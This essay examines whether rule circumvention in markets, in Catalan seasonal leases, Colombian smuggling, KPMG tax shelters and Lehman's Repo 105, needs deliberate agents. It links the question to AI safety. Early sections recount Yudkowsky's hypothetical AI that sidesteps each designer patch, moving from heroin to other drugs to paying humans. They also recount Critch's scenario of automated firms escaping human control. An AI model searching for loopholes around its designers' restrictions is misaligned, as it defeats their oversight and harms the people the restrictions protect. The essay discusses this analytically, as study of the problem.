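# Is market circumvention of rules mindless when the participants mean to evade them?

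## The claim that circumvention needs no agent, and the objection to it

Circumvention means getting the result that a rule exists to prevent, by a route the rule does not cover or its enforcers do not reach. Economists and lawyers have long studied it. Price ceilings lead to queues, side payments and odd new contracts. Bans lead to smuggling, and limits on political donations send the money through other organisations. These responses are so regular that people describe them in the language of physics. Two justices of the US Supreme Court wrote in a campaign finance case that money, "like water, will always find an outlet" (quoted in Ansari 2016, *Judicial Standards for the Anti-Circumvention Rationale in Campaign Finance*).

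One objection to comparing markets with water is that political donors, smugglers and landlords have intentions and water does not. Whether the comparison holds now matters outside campaign finance, because some writers on AI safety treat markets as processes that stay on course with nobody in charge. If markets can get round obstacles in that way, then perhaps a dangerous search needs no agent, meaning something that has aims and acts on its beliefs about how to reach them.

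### A rent cap in Catalonia

In March 2024 Catalonia became the first Spanish region to cap rents under a national housing law of 2023. In the capped areas, a new contract may not charge more than the last contract on the same flat, adjusted for inflation, and large landlords must also keep within a reference index (Cigna 2026, *¿Alquileres más baratos para quién?*). The cap applied at first to 140 municipalities, including Barcelona, and to another 130 from that October. It did not cover seasonal leases, which run for up to eleven months and are designed mainly for students, teachers and other people on temporary stays.

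Catalan News' *Short-term leases* (2024) describes the case of Naoufal Amrani, an engineer in Barcelona whose rental contract dated from 2018. Forty-six days before it ran out, the owner declined to renew it. Amrani tried to negotiate, and the owner offered him an eleven-month contract at €250 more a month, which he signed.

Many others signed seasonal contracts too. Catalan News' *Barcelona rents down 8.9% a year after cap introduced* (2025) gives government figures of 2,242 seasonal contracts in Catalonia in the first quarter of 2024 and 3,417 a year later, a rise from 6.1% to 11% of all new contracts. Those shares imply that ordinary new contracts fell by between 5,000 and 8,500, while seasonal ones rose by 1,175, so seasonal contracts replaced at most a modest part of the ordinary ones lost. Some tenants probably didn't move, since the government counted 11,807 more households renting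 than the year before.

The Catalan parliament then closed the gap with Act 11/2025, which brought seasonal and room rentals under the cap from 1 January 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Catalonia regulates seasonal rentals*, 2025). There were 2,300 seasonal contracts in the first quarter of 2026, about a third fewer than a year earlier (Catalan News, *Barcelona new rents rise 4.6% to €1,137*, 2026). By November, Vicente's *Los alquileres de temporada caen un 40% en Catalunya* (2026) reported a 40% fall since the law. Across Spain, where a decree to limit such lets was still pending, they made up half of all rental offers in September 2026, according to *Hecha la ley, hecha la trampa* (Díez, Jara and colleagues, 2026). That title is a Spanish proverb, roughly "law made, trick made", which leaves out who makes the trick.

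### The nearest unblocked strategy

Researchers who worry about AI call this kind of move a "nearest unblocked strategy", after an Arbital page of that title by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a system picks its highest-scoring option, X. Its designers dislike X, so they add a penalty to everything they consider similar to it. The system then picks the best option that the penalty misses. Options close to X usually score well for the same reason X did, so the new choice may well be the option most similar to X that escapes the penalty.

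Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It does harmless favours until it becomes capable enough to think of giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it plans research into a drug not on the list. Further patches lead it to consider building a separate machine to give the heroin, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Each patch appears to work until the AI's range of options widens again. In MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky told a similar story with smiles as the goal, in which the AI moves from injecting heroin to making brains produce their own opiates. He added that the problem is especially likely when people patch a system and then make it smarter.

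The Arbital page gives three preconditions:

- The AI is a consequentialist, meaning that it picks actions for their results, "or is conducting some other search" that can happen upon X' when something blocks it at X.
- The domain is rich, so nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of X. Noughts and crosses fails this test, because a designer can check every square.
- The designers have no complete specification of what they want. Chess is rich, but a program can identify exactly which final positions count as wins, and so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play.

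The rent cap fits well enough. X is an ordinary lease at the market price, and X' is an eleven-month lease at the market price, sometimes on the same flat with the same tenant. Contract law is a rich domain, and the 2025 act also had to deal with lets by the room. Legislators had no ready formula that would cover Amrani's lease but exempt a visiting teacher's. Unlike in Yudkowsky's story, nobody had to become smarter, because seasonal leases already existed and the cap made them the better deal.

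### The claim

The words "some other search" matter because they allow that something other than a goal-directed agent might move from X to X'. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, another short statement of the problem, has no such clause and describes an AI that is "motivated" to pick the nearest option.

On one view, markets seem able to get around a rule without any agent trying to beat it. People try many ways of trading, and the profitable ones spread. When a rule makes one of them unprofitable, business moves to a similar one.

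Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, from 2021, gives the fullest version of the underlying idea. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. One of Critch's examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the rest carry on, and the walker at the front may change several times. Another is an economy of automated companies that slowly escapes human control. In one variant, governments respond by demanding detailed reports, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries either follow or fall behind. A loop of competitive pressure keeps this going, and Critch declines to call it an agent. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained in a comment as tkgilbert that "agent-agnostic"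 refers to cases where market roles explain more than particular firms do.

Other writers apply the same idea to single AI systems. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger lies in optimisation itself, and discusses a language model that has no wants and does not plan.

Critch's examples support the claim that it does not matter which agents act, but not the claim that no agents act. In his restaurant example, everyone walking there intends to eat.

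### The objection

People who reroute a blocked trade generally know what they are doing. Carme Arcarazo of the Barcelona tenants' union told Catalan News that if landlords can charge €900 on an ordinary lease or any price they like on a short one, those who want to speculate will choose the short one. According to Diari Catalunya's *Barcelona immediately implements seasonal rental regulation and urges Catalan Government to inspect*, the city council calls seasonal lets the "escape route" from the rent cap, a phrase that implies intent.

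Yudkowsky's page is open to the same objection. Its evidence from markets concerns "human economic actors" who expect no penalty for keeping to the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit, and who therefore settle on something that barely evades the wording. Those actors are consequentialists. They show that the first half of the first precondition holds for people, and they leave the "other search" without an example. (The page itself grants that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for algorithms.)

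Even the water metaphor, as its users explain it, depends on people's intentions. Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, argue that political money "has to go somewhere". Their prediction depends on moneyed interests continuing to try to influence elections under any set of rules. Their account of what followed the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* also depends on what candidates wanted. The court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld limits on donations, so candidates who wanted unlimited funds could take only a little from each donor, and they became obsessed with fundraising.

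Still, not every seasonal lease is meant to evade the rules, and the contract counts don't separate leases by motive. A manager at GuestReady, a company that runs such lets, told Catalan News that owners also worry about unpaid rent and about losing the use of their flat for five years. Orozco and Gil-Alonso, geographers at the University of Barcelona, found that mid-term lets in the city almost tripled between 2018 and 2023, before the present cap applied. Earlier research has linked such growth to temporary populations and new working patterns. But they also found that the rise started in 2022, when Spain announced its housing law, and that timing looks more like owners anticipating the law than responding to new demand.

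### Four things "mindless" can mean

The dispute is partly about what "mindless" means. Someone who calls market circumvention mindless may be denying any of four things, and whether the denial is correct in the Catalan case depends on which one they mean.

The shift to seasonal lets in Catalonia was mindless in the sense that it had no planner, meaning a single person or body that foresees the overall result, aims at it and has the power to bring it about. A smuggling boss who redirects every shipment after a border closes would be a planner. The closest Catalonia had to one was the group of parties in the Spanish Congress that voted down an earlier attempt to regulate seasonal lets. Their vote kept seasonal lets available as a way around the rules, but the parties signed no leases, and the shift happened one flat at a time.

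The claim that no one intended the overall pattern is stronger than the claim that no one had the power to produce it, since a person can want a result without being able to bring it about. Amrani's landlord had reason to want a higher rent from one flat, but no obvious reason to want a 52% rise in seasonal contracts across Catalonia, which would only add competitors. A company that manages seasonal lets, however, earns more as the sector grows and may well hope for such a rise. So most of the people who made the pattern probably didn't intend it, but some may have.

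Some philosophers hold that a collective such as a firm can be a group agent that acts on its own aims and beliefs. A market in which such firms trade need not have a mind itself. People do talk as if the market had one. In Ara's *The housing crisis*, the manager of Barcelona's property owners' chamber says of the city's rents, "The market hasn't stopped; it's adapted." The rental figures don't require a literal reading of that remark, but they don't rule one out either.

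A process can be mindless in the sense that no component of it has beliefs, aims or foresight. The standard example is bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that the replicators best at evading attempts to destroy them are the ones that reproduce, so they become harder and harder to weed out. Catalan rentals are plainly not mindless in this sense, because someone read the rule, or asked an agency that had, and wrote "eleven months" into a contract.

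The four denials are also less tightly linked than they seem. A whole can have a mind even if its parts don't, as a person has beliefs although individual neurons have none. A market can also lack a planner even when it is full of landlords who mean to evade the rules. So although nobody planned the shift to seasonal lets, it is false that no minds produced it, and an argument can't infer the second claim from the first.

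### Two accounts of how it happens

On the *selection-based account*, circumvention arises because some ways of trading survive a rule and others do not, whatever anyone intended. Imagine 100 flats, 94 on ordinary leases and 6 on seasonal ones, whose owners never switch from one type to the other. After a cap takes effect, 45 of the owners with ordinary leases sell up. Seasonal lets now make up 6 of the remaining 55 flats, or nearly 11%, though no landlord has evaded the cap. To explain growth in the number of seasonal lets as well as their share, the account adds that owners who do well from them buy more flats, or that newcomers copy whatever they see working. The economist Armen Alchian made the classic argument of this type in 1950. Landlords may still have reasons for what they do, but the account does not need those reasons to explain the circumvention.

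On the *aggregated-intention account*, circumvention is the sum of many deliberate evasions, each planned for the evader's own ends. Every landlord compares the capped rent with the uncapped one, reads the definition of a seasonal lease and switches if the gain is worth the trouble. Because landlords face the same cap with the same gap in it, they arrive at similar contracts without consulting each other. None of them designed the resulting orderly shift, so this is an invisible-hand explanation, but every step is somebody's decision, and landlords and lawyers consciously search for X'.

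Critch similarly distinguishes "agent-focused" from "agent-agnostic" explanations, and regards them as complementary, as chemistry and biology are in explaining the human body. But an agent-focused explanation suggests changing what the participants want, while an agent-agnostic one suggests changing the pressures on them. Both kinds of remedy were proposed in Barcelona, where the mayor asked for inspections and sanctions to pursue fraudsters, and the tenants' union wanted the cap to cover seasonal lets so that switching would no longer pay.

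## What traffickers, lawyers and bankers intend

According to the aggregated-intention account, people know the rule, look for a way round it and take that way on purpose. Catalan landlords left few records of their reasoning, but there are many more from traffickers, tax advisers and investment bankers, because police, courts and official inquiries went through their papers and questioned them. These records overrepresent deliberate evasion, since investigators look for it and people who use a loophole without meaning to don't write incriminating emails about it. The records can therefore show how deliberate evaders think, but not what share of all circumvention is deliberate.

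### Traffickers

Colombia's drug trade outlasted the Medellín and Cali groups that once dominated it. Most explanations were that the government lacked money or that corruption had sapped its will. Michael Kenney (1999), in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, added that traffickers learn. His later article in Spanish, *La capacidad de aprendizaje de las Organizaciones colombianas de narcotráfico*, divides this learning into three steps. Members of a group try different tactics, gather and store information about how each one performs, then keep the tactics that improve results and drop the others. A failure, such as a lost shipment, usually starts the process. Kenney considers the organisation itself to have learned only once the lesson has entered its routines or shared memory, so that it survives when particular people leave.

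Kenney relied on interviews with US and Colombian officials between 1997 and 2000, on press reports and books based on government files, and on a memoir by Max Mermelstein, an American who arranged shipments for the Medellín group and became an informant after his arrest in 1985. Kenney did not sample trafficking groups. Most of the examples concern the large organisations that the police knew best, and much of the testimony about what traffickers were thinking comes from people whose job was to catch them. Kenney's later book, *From Pablo to Osama*, also draws on interviews with former traffickers and reaches much the same conclusion.

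The most detailed episode comes from Mermelstein's memoir. Late in 1981, US authorities chased one of his planes for several hours and forced it to land in Tampa. The pilots had thrown the cargo into the Gulf of Mexico on the way, so the authorities eventually let them go, but the group had lost cocaine worth several million dollars. Mermelstein recalls discussing the loss by telephone with his boss, Jorge Luis Ochoa. They agreed to send no more flights to Florida in December, and the pilots' escape gave them the idea for a new delivery method. Mermelstein's team tested it with a harmless substitute until it worked. Their colleagues in Colombia then needed more trials, which were more expensive, before they could do their part. The group kept using the method after Mermelstein's arrest, and other groups adopted it. Kenney could not establish how it reached them, but thinks it more likely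 spread by word of mouth than through a written manual.

Mermelstein and Ochoa knew what the law forbade and were looking for a way to get the next cargo through. The idea came from an accident, since the pilots were only trying to get rid of evidence. The two men noticed that the accident was useful, then paid for the experiments that turned it into a routine.

Other searches were more systematic. The leaders of the Cali group had their American lawyers read court cases to find out how the authorities had seized shipments and caught operatives. After a two-year government investigation ended in many arrests, the leaders set up a special unit to work out what had gone wrong and how to prevent a repeat. This behaviour is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs and aims.

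*Maritime Interdiction in the War on Drugs in Colombia*, Guerrero Castro's 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, describes a more scattered kind of search. Colombian smugglers buy ordinary fast boats, but they also build vessels, some of which travel partly or wholly under water. Guerrero Castro attributes the wide variety of these vessels to local knowledge and "dispersed peer-innovation", in which many builders work from what they know and learn from one another, without a central design office. The Colombian Navy changed its boats and tactics in response, and its crews also relied on informal know-how they call *malicia indígena*, or local cunning. Guerrero Castro did fieldwork with the navy and the anti-narcotics police, and stresses how unevenly information was spread among the people involved.

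In Kenney's cases, the learner is an organisation with managers who give orders and keep records. The boatbuilders' knowledge is spread among people who may never meet. Every builder still intends the vessel to escape detection, but designs could shift over the years in a direction that no one intended.

### Lawyers

Smugglers hide from enforcers, but lawyers can often work in the open because they aim to place a client's affairs where the rule does not apply. Doreen McBarnet, in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), calls this "creative compliance", which means obeying the letter of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. Her research is based on in-depth interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, mainly in Britain and Australia. Some taxpayers, she writes, pay willingly, some pay under protest, and some cheat. Creative compliers have their lawyers repackage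 what they do, and can then say that it is perfectly legal.

McBarnet thinks evasion depends both on the law, which always leaves gaps and is open to more than one reading, and on an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on". The attitude is necessary because someone has to search the text for gaps and exemptions and then rearrange the client's business to fit them.

One of her examples fits the nearest unblocked strategy pattern almost exactly. British employers and employees pay national insurance, a levy on earnings. It did not apply to shares, so financial firms began to pay large bonuses in shares, which staff could sell at once for cash. The government extended the levy to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". Firms then paid in fine wine, which was not traded on a recognised exchange but which staff could also sell at once. Somebody had to go through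 the new definition phrase by phrase to find that option.

Advisers can also use court rulings to design new schemes. In the *Ramsay* case of the early 1980s, British judges considered a tax scheme made of loans, share issues and sales that cancelled one another out and left the taxpayer with an artificial loss. The judges remarked that it was over by lunch and had no business purpose, and they ruled that courts could look past a scheme's form to its substance. According to McBarnet, advisers read the judgment for clues about what to change. They made later schemes last longer, left some steps uncertain, and added a business purpose, which they took care to record in the minutes.

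Behaviour like this may not reveal what people intend. *Constructing Compliance*, an article on tax law, points out that to accuse someone of keeping to the letter of a rule while avoiding its spirit is to assume that everyone agrees on what the rule requires. If its meaning is in dispute, an adviser may sincerely believe that a scheme is proper, so we can't call the adviser an evader without knowing what the adviser privately thought.

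The accounting firm KPMG left unusually good evidence on that point. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) examined four of the firm's tax products. The subcommittee's Democratic minority staff wrote the report after a bipartisan staff investigation. The report's main case is a shelter called BLIPS, which KPMG sold to 186 people between about October 1999 and October 2000. A bank lent tens of millions of dollars to a shell company with few assets, and added tens of millions more as a "loan premium". The borrower had to keep 101% of the loan on deposit with the same bank, so very little of the money was at risk. The transactions produced a large paper loss, which the client set against other, real income. Together, the buyers claimed losses of $4.4 billion.

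KPMG routinely searched for such products. In 1997 it set up a Tax Innovation Center with about a dozen full-time staff. Employees submitted proposals to an "Idea Bank" on a form where they explained how clients would save money, who would buy the product and how much revenue it might bring in. The target for 2001 was 150 new ideas, and staff had submitted 122 by the end of May. Specialists screened the ideas for legal soundness and likely revenue, a technical office in Washington checked those that passed against tax law, and another department gave final approval. BLIPS was the third in a line of similar products, after FLIP and OPIS. The US tax authority, the IRS, did not publish its warnings about the three until 2000 and 2001, when KPMG's designers had already moved on from FLIP and OPIS.

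The people involved put their doubts in writing. The main technical reviewer of BLIPS resisted for months, then withdrew his objections in an email saying that he did not like the product and would prefer not to be associated with it. A senior colleague asked whether the fees were high enough to make up for the risk of being sued. In a 1998 memo about OPIS, another tax professional assumed that the law required KPMG to register the product with the IRS but advised against doing so, estimating that an average deal would bring in $360,000 in fees and at most $31,000 in penalties. The head of the tax practice decided not to register it, although the official in charge of professional standards told Senate staff that he had advised registration.

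The staff concluded that the shelters had no business purpose other than cutting tax. KPMG denied being a promoter of tax shelters. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Urges Crackdown on Tax Shelter Abuse* reported the firm as saying that the products were not illegal but that it no longer offered them. In a statement in Accounting Today's *KPMG on hot seat at tax shelter hearing* (2003), the firm called them "aggressive tax strategies designed to be sold to multiple clients", which concedes a good deal about their purpose, whether or not they were legal. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over such shelters in an agreement with US prosecutors.

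The buyers probably understood much less. KPMG's standard opinion letter on BLIPS stated in the client's name that the client had independently reviewed the economics of the deal, but staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that many had. Some buyers of KPMG's products might never have looked for a shelter if the firm hadn't approached them. Unlike the landlords in the simplest version of the aggregated-intention account, the buyers did not each have to study the rules, because a few specialists had read the tax code for them. The 186 clients who bought the result need not have known which rule it got round to want the lower tax bill.

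### Bankers

Lehman Brothers, the US investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, used similar legal engineering to make its debts look smaller. *Report of Examiner Anton R. Valukas*, written for the bankruptcy court, reconstructs the practice from internal emails and interviews with former staff.

Banks often raise cash through a repurchase agreement, or "repo", in which they hand over securities and promise to buy them back a few days later. This is in substance a loan, so the bank's balance sheet normally shows both the securities and the debt. But a US accounting standard, SFAS 140, let a bank record the deal as a sale if it had given up control of the securities. Lehman relied on this in deals its staff called Repo 105, handing over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, when about $102 was usual.

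A simplified balance sheet in the examiner's report shows the effect. Suppose Lehman has assets of $800 billion, or 29.6 times its shareholders' equity of $27 billion. If it raises $50 billion through ordinary repos and uses the cash to pay off other debts, one debt replaces another and assets stay at $800 billion. If Lehman records the repos as sales instead, $50 billion of securities leave the balance sheet, the cash still pays off debts, and reported assets fall to $750 billion, or 27.8 times equity. (This ignores the extra 5% of securities.) A week or so later, after the date for the quarterly accounts has passed, Lehman borrows money to buy the securities back.

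The real sums were of this size. Net leverage here is Lehman's own ratio of assets to equity, which leaves out certain assets.

| Quarter | Moved off the balance sheet | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| First quarter 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Second quarter 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

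Lehman's auditors usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as significant.

In 2001, soon after the accounting standard took effect, heads of Lehman's business units in New York and London began several months of discussions with the treasury, accounting, legal and compliance departments about how the firm could use the standard to manage its balance sheet. To count a deal as a sale, Lehman needed a lawyer's written opinion that it was a sale in law. It could not find a US law firm that would give one, but Linklaters, in London, gave one under English law, addressed to Lehman's European company. So when Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, they passed their securities to the European company, which did the deal for them. According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, there was no suggestion that Linklaters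 had acted in conflict with UK law.

So when Lehman could not do the deals under one legal system, it used another, and several people could see each part of the arrangement. Ed Grieb, a former financial controller, knew that no US legal opinion was available and that American securities were going to London for these deals. He told the examiner that he had never connected the two facts. This claim served his interests, but it is also quite possible in a large firm, where a scheme can be deliberate even if some of the people running it have not connected its parts.

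Lehman almost certainly used Repo 105 to shrink its balance sheet. It cost more than an ordinary repo, and Lehman could have done ordinary repos with the same securities and mostly the same partners, so it makes no sense as a way of raising cash. Martin Kelly, another former controller, said that reducing the balance sheet was the only motive. At the end of one quarter, the head of a trading group asked a colleague to take another $2 billion off the balance sheet, through Repo 105 or outright sales, and wrote that cost was irrelevant. Valukas concluded that the deals served an accounting purpose and no business purpose. He did not decide whether they met the accounting standard, but he found enough evidence to support legal claims that Lehman had misled investors by not disclosing them.

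Lehman may not have thought of the idea first. One former executive recalled that the firm developed Repo 105 after senior managers noticed other investment banks doing something similar, though Valukas did not check whether the other banks had done so. By December 2007, Lehman's staff believed theirs was the only large firm still doing it.

### One's own evasion and the market's

We can learn what people intend by asking what they would count as failure. If US agents had seized Mermelstein's next cargo while a rival's got through, American buyers would still have had their cocaine, but Mermelstein would have lost another fortune. So he was not aiming to keep the market supplied, though he and his rivals together did. The US government estimated that Colombian cocaine output rose from 35 tonnes in 1987 to 165 tonnes in 1998, the period in which police broke up the biggest groups.

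The same test works for KPMG. A competitor's shelter could have cost the US Treasury just as much revenue, but it would have earned KPMG nothing. Lehman even had a reason to hope that other banks would not do the same, because investors compared its leverage with theirs. If all of them had shrunk their balance sheets in the same way, Lehman would have looked no better.

Some participants aimed at more than a single evasion. KPMG's managers wanted hundreds of clients to use their shelters, and one email to staff read "SELL, SELL, SELL!!" The leaders of the big Colombian groups came even closer to being planners before their fall. Sidney Zabludoff, a CIA economist whom Kenney interviewed, estimated that about ten core organisations supplied some 60% of the cocaine that reached the US and Europe. Their leaders coordinated buyers, processors and transporters across several countries. But they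 did this for the profit and safety of their own businesses, and the trade continued after the police caught them.

A person can also know about a pattern without wanting it. KPMG's 1998 memo, which drew on an inquiry into competitors' practices, reported that none of them registered the tax products they sold to individuals. The memo treats this as a fact about the competition and argues that a firm that registered its products could not compete. If every firm reasons this way, none will register, although any of them might prefer that they all had to. The memo gives no sign of an agreement between the firms, though whether they share an intention is a separate question.

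Even inside one company, the total can exceed what anyone planned. Lehman's management set a limit of $25 billion on these deals at the end of a quarter, but the total was about double that at the end of each of the first two quarters of 2008. Senior managers had also set balance sheet targets for each business, and as the deadline approached, people on the trading desks did whatever would meet their own target.

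People who meant to evade a rule did not necessarily know how. Mermelstein's group got its idea from an accident and needed repeated trials to make it work. Smugglers' boat designs spread from builder to builder. PricewaterhouseCoopers and Wachovia Bank also sold versions of FLIP, and Wachovia had started by sending clients to KPMG. Traffickers find out whether a method works by using it. The lawyers McBarnet describes depended least of these groups on trial and error, because they could check an idea against the words of a rule before anyone acted on it. But McBarnet says of creative compliance that nobody can know whether a scheme is legal until it has won or lost in court, and that many schemes survive only because nobody challenges them.

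In the Mermelstein story, people compared results and chose what to keep, although Kenney's description of traffickers as selecting and retaining what works sounds like natural selection. It is less clear who chose in Kenney's most ambitious example, the break-up of the Colombian industry in the 1990s. After police removed the leaders of the big groups, between 350 and 400 small ones took over, according to the head of Colombia's national police. Many had only ten to fifteen members. Kenney argues from interviews with police intelligence officials that the surviving traffickers had learnt that the old organisations were too large and too visible, so they kept their own groups small and put survival ahead of profit.

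Many traffickers may well have reasoned like that about their own group. But Kenney calls the break-up of the whole industry a deliberate and strategic response, and the interviews don't support that. Nobody decided that Colombia should have 400 small trafficking groups instead of a few large ones. If the police keep arresting the heads of large organisations, small ones will make up a larger share of those left, whether or not the traffickers have learnt anything.

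## How selection changes a market when nobody changes plans

Arrests can leave a drug trade with smaller groups even if no trafficker has learnt anything. The selection-based account of circumvention extends this reasoning to any rule that burdens some ways of trading more than others, even if nobody knows the rule exists.

### Alchian's travellers

The account goes back to a dispute among economists about whether businesses maximise profit, in which one side argued that managers don't think in terms of textbook cost curves. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could predict how an industry would change without settling that dispute.

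A firm that can't foresee the future can't simply pick the most profitable action, because each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. One plan may have a higher average profit but also a higher risk of ruin, and the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which plan is better.

Firms can survive without maximising anything. Those that make a profit stay in business, whether the profit came from skill, habit or luck, and those that make losses disappear. Alchian calls this test "realized positive profits". A firm can pass it by doing better than its actual rivals, as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

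Alchian isolates the effect of the test by imagining thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might take their drivers for shrewd planners. If the petrol then moves to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the new pattern without knowing what any driver thinks.

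The Catalan rent cap was like moving the petrol to the second road, because it favoured owners who already let by the season. The example also shows that selection works only if some travellers happen to be on the second road when the petrol arrives, since otherwise everyone would be stranded.

Alchian applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose that wages rise, and every business owner says in a survey that he doesn't adjust his workforce in response. Firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs and are more likely to survive. The average surviving firm therefore uses less labour than the average firm did before, as textbook theory predicts, even though the owners told the truth. Alchian concludes that individual motivation and foresight, "while sufficient, are not necessary" for the industry to shift.

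Even long success is weak evidence of foresight. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century, or a smuggling ring that has escaped the police for ten years, may also have survived by luck, and we can't tell without knowing how many others started.

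Alchian twice denies that his argument shows people in business lack foresight. He describes the travellers as an extreme case to which a realistic theory must add purposes. The second half of the paper adds two kinds of purposeful behaviour, imitation and trial and error. People imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, partly because they can't work out the best action themselves. Some imitate badly and stumble on an improvement, which others then copy. Alchian doubts that trial and error leads people to the best available method. A short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the heap. When conditions keep changing, people also can't judge a trial by comparing today's result with yesterday's.

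Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. The economist Edith Penrose criticised this use of biology, and Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on it. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, largely agrees, and traces the argument to statistics and to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following each molecule. Alchian's theory likewise does not require firms to know the laws of economics.

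### Separating survival from switching

The travellers never change road, but imitators do. A real market probably contains both kinds of people, so it would help to have a way of measuring how much each contributes. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation that does this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols mean the following when the population is a group of traders:

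- z is the trait of interest, such as whether a trader uses a certain route. The bar means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait between two dates.
- w is a trader's fitness, meaning how much of the later population that trader accounts for. If traders only survive or fail, w is 1 for a survivor and 0 for the rest.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if traders with the trait do better than those without it, and dividing it by average fitness gives the part of the change due to selection.
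- Δz is the change in a trader's own trait. E(wΔz) is the average of those changes weighted by fitness, so a trader who switches and then fails anyway adds nothing. Biologists call this part transmission, and in the cases here it amounts to switching.

The derivation starts from the later average, E(w(z + Δz))/w̄, in which every trader counts in proportion to fitness and has the new trait value. Subtracting the earlier average, z̄, leaves E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ plus the switching term. Since Cov(w, z) is by definition E(wz) − w̄z̄, the first part equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, measures fitness relative to the average, which makes w̄ equal to 1 and removes the division.

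Suppose 100 smugglers supply a market, 80 by sea and 20 by land. New patrols leave 50% of the sea smugglers and 90% of the land smugglers in business. Half of the surviving sea smugglers then switch to land.

| Stage | By sea | By land | Land share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patrols | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After the patrols | 40 | 18 | 31% |
| After half the surviving sea smugglers switch | 20 | 38 | 65.5% |

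In the equation, let z be 1 for land and 0 for sea. Average fitness is 0.58, since 58 of the 100 survive. For the first term, the covariance is 0.18 − (0.58 × 0.20), or 0.064, and dividing by 0.58 gives 0.11. For the second term, 20 of the original 100 survive and switch, so E(wΔz) is 0.20, and dividing by 0.58 gives 0.345. The land share rises by 45.5 percentage points, of which selection contributes 11 and switching 34.5.

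Selection raised the land share from 20% to 31% with no one switching, yet the number of land smugglers fell from 20 to 18. So far the patrols have worked, because 42 smugglers have gone. For the trade to get round the patrols, someone has to carry the missing goods. If buyers still want 100 loads and all 58 survivors expand equally, each carries about 1.7 loads, and 31 loads go by land instead of 20. The survivors decide to carry more, but they make no decision about the route, so the trade can recover and move towards land without anyone having chosen land because of the patrols.

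Selection alone also eliminates most of the smugglers. If the same patrols return each season and nobody switches or joins, the land share goes from 31% to 45%, then 59%, then 72%. It takes four seasons to pass the 65.5% reached after one round of switching, and by then only 18 of the 100 smugglers are left.

Selection accounts for less of the change when people act early. Suppose half of the sea smugglers hear about the patrols in advance and switch to land before the patrols begin. The land share then rises 53 points to 73%, and selection accounts for just over 4 of those points, because many of the smugglers whom the patrols would have caught are no longer at sea.

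The equation's users readily admit that it is an identity, true by definition, and predicts nothing. Gardner compares it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents, which doesn't help forecast a match, though a beginner could learn from it what winning is. To apply the equation, a researcher has to follow individual traders and record who failed and who switched.

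Market totals alone can't show whether selection caused a change. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulates 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which every new singer learns from five singers of the previous generation. Songs become simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the graphs of average complexity look almost identical. In one version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs, so selection alone makes songs simpler. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they prefer teachers with complicated songs, but the effect of forgetting outweighs that preference.

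The rise in the seasonal share of new Catalan contracts is a total of this kind. It would look the same if ordinary landlords had left the market, if they had switched to seasonal lets, or if enough had switched to hide a higher failure rate among seasonal lets. Amrani's landlord did switch, but we can't tell from one case how many others switched and how many left.

### Who is in the room

During the Second World War Alchian devised tests to select air crew. Such tests determine who flies without teaching anyone to fly. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a similar distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), using the example of a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, since the children learnt from parents and teachers and would still be able to read if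 the school had turned them away.

Sober used the example to argue that natural selection explains what a population is like but not why an individual organism has its traits. Helgeson (2015) gives a careful version of the claim in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*. In this version, Sober holds that selection can't explain why a particular organism has a trait rather than lacking it, because if past selection had differed enough to remove the trait, different parents would have bred and that organism would never have existed.

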